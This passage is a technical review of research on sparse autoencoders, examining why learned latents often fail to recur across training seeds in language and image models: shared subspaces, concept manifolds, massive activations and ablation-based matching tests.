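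A classifier trained on one seed did almost as well on another, so unstable latents point towards a similar part of the space in every run. This is slightly different from lying in the same subspace, because a subspace that contains a vector also contains its opposite, whereas this classifier scores a vector by how far it points in one direction.

The most direct way to compare the subspaces is to project one seed's unstable latents onto the r leading singular directions of another seed's unstable latents and compute the share of squared length that remains. For example, if the leading directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) keeps all of its squared length and (0.6, 0, 0.8) keeps 36%. Averaged over all pairs of seeds, one seed's leading directions captured another seed's unstable latents nearly as well as that other seed's own leading directions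 did.

This is good evidence that the region recurs, but a large subspace captures a lot by chance. Any 500 orthogonal directions would capture about 65% of the squared length of random vectors in 768 dimensions. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, which could make latents of every kind concentrate in the same part of the space. A useful control would be to project one seed's unstable latents onto the leading directions of another seed's stable latents. If those directions captured the unstable latents equally well, the shared region wouldn't be specific to unstable latents.

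### A synthetic model with a hidden plane

To test whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions can point anywhere, and the other 20 lie in one plane, a rank-2 subspace. Each activation is the sum of eight directions, each with a coefficient of 1. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on these activations.

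The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary directions almost perfectly, and these reappeared in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25 and matched the true directions much less closely. Other ranks and numbers of active directions gave the same split.

The directions in the plane are hard to recover because their contributions add up to a single point. On average, 1.6 of the 20 directions are active at a time. When two are active, many other pairs could produce the same point, so the SAE can achieve low reconstruction error without finding the right pair.

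However, a different choice of axes within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. If a run placed 20 latents at random angles in the plane, a given direction in the plane would have a match at 0.7 about 99.7% of the time. For the rate to be near 0.25, either many of the learned latents must point partly out of the plane or only a few can lie in it. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' findings that the learned latents for the plane had a lower effective rank than the rest, and that their subspaces were more similar across seeds than expected by chance, but not identical.

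The choice of axes better explains the lack of matches between runs when the subspace has more dimensions. With 20 random latents in a ten-dimensional subspace, the chance of a match falls to about 15%. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spread over hundreds of dimensions, so runs could easily share a subspace but have few matching latents in it.

The true directions in the plane are also recoverable from the data, even though no latent represents them well. Suppose the true direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the SAE uses (1, 0). The error is (−0.2, 0.6), and adding the SAE's vector back to it gives (0.8, 0.6). Gerasimov and colleagues applied this correction to activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, then clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the original latents were. The method isn't practical yet because it requires knowing how many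 directions to look for. Retraining the encoder with the corrected directions held fixed didn't improve explained variance.

At a reappearance rate of 0.25, a consensus filter that keeps a latent if it has a match in at least three of four other runs would keep only about 5% of this plane's latents. The discarded latents are poor copies of the true directions, but removing them would also remove the dictionary's only description of a plane that contributes to roughly five out of six activations. A consensus filter can therefore discard real structure, even in noiseless data.

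Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can make latents unstable, but say their results don't prove that it produces every unstable latent in a real language model.

### Concept manifolds

Language models seem to store some concepts in more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lie along a smooth, low-dimensional shape, or manifold. The days of the week form a ring. Moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

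Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group fires everywhere on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch of the manifold. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping latents and no small group that accounts for the whole shape. They trained five types of SAE on Llama and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, firing once every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

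Bhalla and colleagues argue that seeds naturally disagree in this situation because several sets of axes or patches can describe the same shape equally well. They offer this as an explanation of earlier findings about seeds. The explanation applies most clearly to manifolds that need several dimensions or get only a few latents. On a flat ring, by contrast, four or more evenly spaced latents would always match those of another run at a threshold of 0.7, however the two sets were rotated.

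Their artificial data also suggest why a larger k might increase disagreement. As k rose, the SAEs moved from shattering to capture and then to dilution, in which many redundant latents fire for each point. More redundancy gives each run more ways to divide up the same manifold, which fits the finding that the unstable share rose with k on GPT-2.

### SAEs built from groups of directions

If concepts occupy subspaces, an SAE could use subspaces as its units. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) replaces each decoder vector with a small group of vectors. The encoder selects a limited number of groups for each activation, and any combination of directions within a selected group can be active. A penalty on each group's matrix discourages the group from using unnecessary dimensions.

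They also prove why single directions are a poor fit. If a feature fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and an SAE may use only k directions for it at a time, with k below d, the number of directions needed for a maximum error ε grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a plane where only one direction can be active at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed error doubles the minimum number of directions. If two directions can be active at once and their coefficients can be negative, two directions are enough for zero error.

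In Mistral-7B, an open language model, 12 latents contributed most to the representation of months in an ordinary SAE, while two groups did so in the subspace-aware SAE. One of those groups contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, the subspace-aware SAEs had less feature absorption than ordinary ones but reconstructed activations less accurately.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built similar SAEs for image models and tested them on artificial manifolds. When they matched each manifold to a single group, the group explained 93 to 97% of the variance in the manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, groups used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available. Fel and colleagues suspect that the same design would fit language less well.

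Those groups are far smaller than the region of 450 to 500 dimensions that GPT-2's unstable latents occupy. That region could be made of hundreds of small subspaces that each recur across runs, or it could be one broad region in which every run scatters its latents differently. Gerasimov and colleagues' tests can't distinguish these possibilities because they pool all the unstable latents of a run. A consensus method needs the small subspaces to recur, because agreement on one broad region wouldn't identify any particular concept.

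### Matching groups instead of latents

A consensus method for subspaces would have to group latents within each run before comparing runs. Grouping latents by the cosine of their decoder vectors is unreliable, because latents that span a subspace can be perpendicular to each other. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents on three known manifolds. Decoder cosine failed to separate the manifolds, while two measures based on which latents fire together worked best. One was the probability that a latent fires given that another does. The other came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents promotes or suppresses joint firing after accounting for their individual firing rates and the other latents. The Ising model can also link latents that almost never fire together because they cover different patches of a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues still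 describe grouping latents after training as a workaround, since some latents respond to several manifolds.

The method would then compare the groups' spans through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The average of the squared cosines measures the overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces even if the runs use different axes. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. The match threshold would have to depend on group size, because larger subspaces overlap more by chance.

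In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried a version of this on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. They took five latents that respond to known functional sites in proteins but have no close counterpart in two other seeds. For each one, they collected up to eight latents in each seed whose firing correlated most with its own, and compared the spans of these groups.

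| Latents | Mean subspace overlap across seeds |
|---|---|
| Five functional-site latents | 0.13 |
| Latents that failed the interpretability test | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
| Latents for single amino acids | 0.36 |

Random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of about 0.02, so 0.13 is above chance, but it is no higher than the overlap for latents without a clear meaning. Jedryszek and Crook therefore found no evidence that these sites have a shared subspace. Their sample was only five latents, and they didn't vary the group size or the minimum correlation. The grouping step also appears to lose a lot of real agreement. The amino-acid latents are reproducible, but their overlap was only 0.36 when Jedryszek and Crook matched them by firing, compared with 0.85 when they matched them by decoder cosine.

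Even if a subspace is matched between runs, its axes still differ, which leaves open how to interpret it. Fel and colleagues use the length of a group's contribution to measure how strongly the concept is present, then run a principal component analysis on the contributions to get axes ordered by how much the concept varies along them. Two runs that recover the same contributions would get the same axes, up to sign, even if they had learned different vectors. This fails for a perfectly even ring, because it varies equally in every direction of its plane and so has no preferred axes.

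## Important latents that fail to recur

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan find that the latents ranked most important in several language models recur less often than the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if recurrence were a sign that a latent matters to the network. They trace this to a single direction that dominates the activations.

### One dominant direction

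Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early feedforward blocks write these values, which turn the token into an attention sink, meaning that it attracts attention regardless of its content.

Variance depends on squared lengths, so a few tokens with very large activations can outweigh all the others. Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 1 in unrelated directions and one token has an activation of length 60. That token accounts for 3,600 of the 3,699 units of squared length, or 97%. The first principal component (PC1), which is the direction along which the activations vary most, then points almost exactly along that token's activation. Activations like these, which vary much more in some directions than in others, are called anisotropic.

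At the middle layer of GPT-2, the first principal component (PC1) explains 97% of the variance, but only 4% if the first position of each text is left out. Llama 3.1 8B behaves the same way. On Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 explains over 99% with or without the first position, so massive activations must also occur on later tokens.

This can make an SAE's explained variance misleading. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

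unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share outside PC1

The Qwen SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

### The fifty most important latents

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten models, with five seeds for most models. They used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and gave each SAE four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions (3,072 latents for GPT-2). The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data.

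To measure a latent's importance, they put the SAE's reconstruction into the model, set that latent to zero, and recorded how much the next-token loss rose. To decide whether another run shared a latent, they used the looser matching rule with the usual threshold of 0.7. The table gives the average share of latents with a match in another run. The last column is for SAEs trained on activations with PC1 removed.

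| | PC1's share of variance | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
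| Gemma 2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, Qwen and the three larger Pythia models, 4 to 13% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another run (the paper's introduction gives 5 to 11%), compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents drawn at random.

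In both Gemma models, which are less anisotropic, the top 50 latents instead recurred much more often than the average latent. The same contrast appeared between layers of Pythia-1.4B in a separate experiment with two seeds. At layer 12, where PC1 held 93% of the variance, only 8% of the top 50 were shared. At the last layer, where PC1 held 11%, 96% were shared.

However, the Gemma result depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by each latent's value times the gradient of the loss, only 16% of the top 50 on Gemma 2-9B were shared.

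Even in GPT-2, the reversal affects only the very top of the ranking. The sharing rates that they report for the top 50, 150 and 300 latents imply these rates for each band:

| Importance rank in GPT-2 | 1–50 | 51–150 | 151–300 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with another run | 5.5% | 66% | 74% | 45% |

Apart from the first 50, important latents do recur more often. Across all latents, the rank correlation between importance and recurrence was weak but positive in every model (0.11 to 0.19).

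### How runs divide the dominant direction

Suppose PC1 is the first axis and a token's activation is (100, 0, 0). Run A has the latents (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0). When each has a value of 100, they add up to the activation because their second entries cancel. Run B has the latents (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which add up to the same vector when each has a value of 100. Both reconstructions are exact, but every latent in run A has a cosine of only 0.25 with every latent in run B.

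A single latent along (1, 0, 0) would also work, but TopK does not favor it because both solutions fit easily within 64 active latents. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK solutions reconstruct such a direction exactly.

They call the latents that share the work "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the latents that fire. Tiles have a moderate cosine with PC1 (about 0.1 or more), and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. In contrast, the rare latents that point almost straight along PC1, with a cosine of at least 0.77, recurred in every run. Four of the ten dictionaries had one such latent, Gemma 2-2B had two, and the other five had none.

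The cancellation also explains why tiles rank so high. Deleting run A's first latent leaves (50, −87, 0), which has only half of the correct value and a large component that was never in the activation. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top-50 latent that is perpendicular to PC1 caused 97.5% of the damage of removing the whole latent. A tile's importance score therefore mostly measures the damage from leaving its partners uncancelled.

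Tiles clearly show that the latents that lower the training loss most don't always recur across runs. They reconstruct a direction that holds almost all of the variance, so few latents lower the loss more. But the loss constrains only their sum, and each run can reach that sum with a different set of directions.

### Removing PC1 or changing the training

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by subtracting the PC1 component from each activation, training the SAE on what remained, and adding the component back to the output. This "bypass" raised the top-50 sharing rate to at least 73% in every model. It also lowered the reconstruction error outside PC1, by 34% on Qwen and by 1 to 5% on the others, partly because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 whenever a massive activation occurs.

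Removing more than one component made little further difference. On Pythia-160M, the top-50 sharing rate was 4% with none removed, 86% with one removed, and between 74% and 90% with two to 50 removed.

However, bypass hardly changed the reproducibility of the whole dictionary. On GPT-2, the sharing rate for all latents fell from 46.6% to 44.3%. Massive activations explain why the top-ranked latents fail to recur, but not why about half of the dictionary also fails to recur.

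Delisle and Tan also raised the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared from 6.4% to 94.9% by adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, with little change in sparsity or accuracy. The penalty favours latents close to PC1, because the two-latent solution above needs values that total 200, while a single aligned latent needs only 100. But latents with a moderate cosine with PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number grew from 65 to about 1,300 per run. The two-latent example doesn't explain why these latents became reproducible instead of being replaced by one aligned latent.

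In another experiment, starting one latent exactly on PC1 reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing to 68%. The error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, and about a quarter fewer latents stayed alive.

With an already trained SAE, one can exclude from the ranking every latent whose cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.1 or more. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents, and 77.5 to 96% of the 50 most important remaining latents are shared.

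The new top 50 are also more useful for editing the model. Delisle and Tan took sentences in which the subject determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". They chose five latents from each top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. An edit succeeded if the model both switched verbs after this replacement and kept its verb when the values came from a sentence that differed only in some other noun. No edit succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original top 50. Excluding latents aligned with PC1 raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. On Gemma 2-2B, about 65% of edits succeeded either way. In the affected models, a high importance score had little to do with whether a latent was useful for this task.

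### Why the GPT-2 masking experiment found the opposite

In the 96-run experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking stable latents did more damage than masking four times as many unstable ones. Both experiments used TopK with k = 64 on GPT-2's residual stream, but they differed in other ways:

| | Masking experiment | Importance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | Output of layer 6, counting from 0 |
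| Latents | 16,384 | 3,072 |
| Training activations | 1 billion | 5 million, each used about 16 times |
| Latents removed | Random groups, stable or unstable | One at a time |
| Result | Average over ten draws | The 50 largest effects |

The layer probably matters little. The activations are the same if Gerasimov and colleagues also count from zero and take the input to layer 7. Even if the layers differ by one, massive activations usually persist through the middle of a model. On Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 87 to 93% of the variance at every layer from 3 to 8.

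The choice of importance measure clearly affects how many top latents are shared. With the same trained SAEs, leaving the first position out of the loss used for ranking raised GPT-2's top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70%. Sharing also rose, to 83%, when Delisle and Tan used a gentler ablation that replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values of the same latent instead of zero. On Pythia-1.4B, sharing was still only 27.5% with this ablation, so zeroing isn't the whole cause of the low rate there.

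The difference in sampling does not seem enough to explain the discrepancy. Random groups reflect typical latents while the top 50 are the extremes, and the ranking shows that both patterns can hold in one dictionary, but random sampling should still have included some tiles. GPT-2 had about 65 tiles whether the dictionary had 1,536, 3,072 or 6,144 latents. If an SAE with 16,384 latents also had 65, nearly all of them would count as unstable, and they would make up about 4% of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents. Masking 400 unstable latents would then remove around 16 tiles. Removing one latent from the original top 50 raised the loss by 0.097 on average, so masking that many unstable latents should have raised it a lot.

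The 96 runs may have had few tiles because their activations had no dominant direction. As evidence, their SAEs explained only 89% of the variance, while an SAE that reconstructs a direction holding 97% of the variance must explain at least about 97%. The 89% is close to the 86% that Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs explained outside PC1.

Several choices could have had this effect, such as leaving out first positions, normalising each activation, or using longer texts, where first positions are a smaller share of the tokens. For a published Pythia-160M SAE, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% with texts of 128 tokens to 33% with texts of 2,049. For a GPT-2 SAE from OpenAI, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 was 10.9 times the reported unexplained share on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on normalised ones. It is still a conjecture that the two experiments differ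 in one of these choices. Measuring PC1's share of the variance in the activations of the 96 runs would test it.

### Similar function with different latents

Two SAEs can work about equally well with different latents even without massive activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It used four types of SAE on Gemma 2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and filtered out activations more than ten times the usual length.

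They counted shared latents with Paulo and Belrose's strict rule:

| Shared with the 500-million-token SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Performance differed much less. Gemma's BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.007 below the reference on next-token prediction, measured from zero to one, with 5 million tokens and 0.002 below with 50 million. Of the eight SAEBench scores, only unlearning differed significantly at 50 million. But each of these tests compared just four pairs of SAEs, so it could easily have missed real differences.

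Some latents that failed the strict rule were still related to the reference. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Many latents may have been converging on the same direction when the data ran out. Ghosh and colleagues used each retained activation once, so 5 million tokens would fill about 2,400 batches, against 244,000 for the reference. They also describe the number of training steps as fixed, which is hard to reconcile with these batch counts. If the smaller runs did take fewer steps, the experiment can't separate the effect of less data from that of shorter training.

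The comparison also doesn't cleanly test the effect of the seed. In two of the three printed pairs of matched latents, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might therefore agree even less.

*PhysSAE* reports a more extreme case. Patil and colleagues studied physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time as input and learn to output the solution of a differential equation. They trained three small networks on each of six problems, then trained three ReLU SAEs with 512 latents each on the 128-unit last hidden layer of each network.

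Only 1 to 2% of latents paired between SAEs trained on the same network had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The average similarity was about 0.35, not far above the roughly 0.27 expected for the nearest match among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions. Weak sparsity may be one reason for the low similarity. Between 77 and 141 latents were active at a time, which leaves many ways to describe a vector with 128 entries.

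Individual latents still tracked physical quantities. For the heat equation, the best latent's correlation with the steepness of the temperature curve averaged 0.85. When the best-aligned latents were removed, 80% of the change fell within 17% of the domain on average, compared with 70% of the domain for principal components.

Patil and colleagues conclude that this localisation is a property of the network rather than of any particular SAE, but their evidence is weak. They measured it across networks trained from different seeds, using only the first SAE on each, so they didn't test whether it holds when the SAE seed changes. They also cite a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but their table lists 0.11 to 0.33. Repeating the removals with the other two SAEs on each network would test the claim directly.

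### What a recurrence filter would discard

Discarding every latent without a match would remove nearly all of the tiles. This is mostly a benefit for someone who wants a list of concepts. The original top 50 were no use for editing verbs, and automatic explanations predicted the firing of GPT-2's 100 most important latents less well than that of random latents.

Filtering out latents that fail to recur could do serious harm if someone puts the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. The model depends on the PC1 component even though the latents that supply it are arbitrary. When Delisle and Tan replaced that component with its average value, GPT-2's next-token loss rose from 3.9 to 4.7 and Qwen's from 2.6 to 8.4. A filtered dictionary would therefore need some other way to represent PC1. Tuning after the filter might restore it, but probably by creating new latents that differ from run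 to run.

It would be safer to remove PC1 before training, carry it separately, and then compare seeds. Even then, a filter based on a single other run would discard about 13 of GPT-2's 50 most important remaining latents. Before deleting unmatched latents, one could measure the effect of removing them individually and in groups, since removing tiles one at a time exaggerates their importance.

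## Whether matched latents have the same effect when removed

Removing a latent subtracts its value times its decoder vector from every activation. The effect therefore depends on when the latent fires as well as on its direction, and the cosine of two decoder vectors measures only direction. Suppose latents A and B come from different seeds, have the same decoder vector, and take these values on four tokens:

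| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The decoder vectors of latents A and B have a cosine of 1, but removing A changes tokens 1 and 3, while removing B changes tokens 2 and 4. This difference matters for deleting a concept or monitoring when it occurs, but not for steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the decoder vector to every activation without using the latent's own values.

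Paulo and Belrose partly guard against this by also comparing encoder vectors, and Lim and colleagues checked that stable latents on Pythia-70M fire on mostly the same tokens as their matches. Neither group compared how matched latents affect the model.

### Removing a latent and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li makes that comparison on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SigLIP on images paired with text. Both split an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch at every layer, much as a language model does for each token.

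For each model and layer, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Li used the Hungarian algorithm to pair every sampled latent with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs. Li then removed the first latent of each pair, ran the rest of the model on 500 held-out images, and recorded how the final output changed on every patch. Li repeated this with the matched latent.

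Write δ for the change in output from removing the first latent and δ′ for the change from removing its match. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over the images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two changes is at most half as long as the first change. If δ is (4, 0), these are the errors for several possible matches:

| Change from removing the match | Output error | Result |
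|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.06 | Pass |
| (2, 0) | 0.25 | Pass |
| (4, 3) | 0.56 | Fail |
| (0, 0) | 1 | Fail |

The measure isn't symmetric. With (2, 0) as the first change and (4, 0) as the second, the error is 1, but swapping them gives 0.25, so a pair can pass in one order and fail in the other.

### How many pairs pass

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
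| Latents in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active latents | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of those that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |

"Both cosines" means the cosine similarities of the decoder vectors and of the encoder vectors. Every pair that passed the removal test had both cosines above 0.7, so a rule like Paulo and Belrose's would have missed none of them. But it would also have accepted many pairs whose latents have different effects when removed, including 41% of the pairs it accepted at layer 6 of DINOv2. Counts of shared latents at the usual threshold can therefore overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

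The pass rate depends less on the exact limit than on the setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it was 7.5% with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.5. At layer 11, the same limits gave 61.1% and 74.9%.

The SAEs with the most active latents had the lowest pass rate, but the settings also differ in model, layer and dictionary size. A cleaner comparison comes from layer 11 of DINOv2, where Li developed the test. There, 41% of pairs passed with SAEs of 6,144 latents, and 70% passed with dictionaries half that size. When Paulo and Belrose counted matches on Pythia, they also found a higher match rate with smaller dictionaries.

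All of these SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, which for DINOv2 gives about a million activations, each used around 80 times. The pass rates might rise with more images, since SAEs trained on more text agree more across seeds. The output test has not yet been run on TopK SAEs or language models, which account for most of the evidence on recurrence.

### Controls

A pass rate means little without knowing how often unrelated latents pass. Li used three controls:

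| Pairs that pass | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs with random decoder vectors | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 |
| SAEs trained on surrogate data | Not trained | 0 of 2,560 | 1 of 2,560 |
| Shuffled matches | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |

The random-decoder SAEs kept their initial decoder vectors and learned only their encoders and offsets. This control is easy to beat because a random vector in hundreds of dimensions almost never points close to a given direction.

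The surrogate data were random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, so they vary most along the same directions but lack any finer structure. There were almost no passes, which shows that learning the covariance isn't enough to reproduce a latent's effect. It would also be useful to match the surrogate SAEs against each other, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with SAEs trained on a random GPT-2.

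Shuffling gave each latent the match of another latent from the same SAE, which changed the pairing but not the trained SAEs. The correctly matched pairs of the same latents passed 11%, 45% and 70% of the time.

Li also checked the role of firing with a copy of an SAE that kept the decoder vectors but shuffled the encoder vectors and offsets among the latents. Every latent in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its match in the original, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

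### Replacing one latent with several

A latent with no one-to-one counterpart in the other SAE might still be split across several latents there. To test this, Li built replacements by combining the other SAE's latents in two ways. A greedy search selected up to eight latents, at each step adding the one that brought the sum closest to the original latent's contribution. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE.

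| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy search | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Ridge regression added only 41 to 62 passes, even though it could use thousands of latents. It succeeded at most 11 times in any setting among pairs that lacked a close match in both cosines. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures, at least when the pieces add up with fixed weights.

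This limits the practical use of a shared subspace. On GPT-2, unstable latents occupy similar regions across runs. If they do here too, another run's latents may span the region where a given latent lies, even though no fixed combination of them fires when that latent does. A replacement whose weights vary with the input might work better.

### What was planned in advance

Before measuring the three settings, Li chose the limit of 0.25, the random-decoder and surrogate controls, a rule for predicting passes from cosines, and three comparisons. The required margin was ten percentage points, or less when the baseline was above 80%.

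In the first comparison, matched pairs passed more often than control pairs in every setting. The result was closest at layer 6 of DINOv2, where the pass rate was 11.9% and the lower end of its 95% interval was 9.6%.

Second, Li tested whether the output test agrees with itself more often than the cosine rule agrees with it. Li split the scoring images in half and compared how often a pair had the same outcome on both halves with how often the cosine rule predicted the outcome. The difference exceeded the required margin in only one setting, by a single pair, and in no setting on a new set of images. So the planned analysis doesn't establish that the output test adds much to a strict rule based on both cosines.

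The third question was whether latents that pass keep their meaning. Li named a latent after an object category, such as a type of animal, if that category accounted for at least half of its activation. More than nine in ten latents got no name, which left too few for the comparison. However, of the 30 failing pairs in which both latents had a name, 29 had the same name, which suggests that latents with the same meaning can have different effects when removed.

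Li added the shuffled matches after scoring these comparisons, along with a cheaper way to predict the output test.

### The layer error

The output test is slow because it runs the rest of the model for every latent removed. Li's alternative compares what the two latents contribute at the layer where the SAEs were trained. It uses the same ratio as the output error, but with contributions instead of changes in output.

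Let z and z′ be the two latents' values on a token, and d and d′ their decoder vectors, each of length one. The squared distance between their contributions is

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z′² + z² − 2zz′(d · d′)

Summing over all tokens and dividing by the sum of z² gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, and r is the L2 norm of the match's values divided by that of the first latent's. The code cosine ρ is the cosine similarity between the two lists of values. It is 1 if the latents fire on the same tokens in the same proportions and 0 if they never fire together.

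Suppose two latents fire equally strongly overall, so r = 1, and have a decoder cosine of 0.97:

| Code cosine ρ | Layer error | Result at a limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.16 | Pass |
| 0.70 | 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.64 | Fail |

Both pairs would count as excellent matches by decoder cosine.

The formula also shows that the usual threshold is lenient. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². For this to be at most 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.8 therefore fail even if they fire on exactly the same tokens. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched latents. If this is close to the code cosine and r is 1, a pair with that correlation needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.97 to pass.

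This doesn't rule out using a threshold of 0.7 to check whether two runs found related latents, but that threshold is too low to assume that one latent can replace the other.

### Predicting which pairs pass

Li compared two rules. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted both thresholds on the SAEs used to develop the test. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25, or 0.246 in the later checks.

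| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original images** | | | |
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| **New images** | | | |
| Cosine rule | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Layer rule | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| Code cosine alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| **New latents** | | | |
| Cosine rule | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| Layer rule | 33 | 32 | 38 |

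On the original images, the cosine rule was wrong on 2.2 to 3.4% of pairs and the layer rule on 0.9 to 1.3%. These rates are low partly because many pairs are easy to reject. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the cosine rule wrongly rejected 53 of the 304 passing pairs, or 17%. It seldom accepted a pair that fails, which is the more harmful mistake. It did so four times at layer 6 of DINOv2, 15 times at layer 11 and once on SigLIP.

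Although Li added the layer rule later, its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of latents from the same SAEs. Nobody has yet tested it on SAEs trained from other seeds or on another model.

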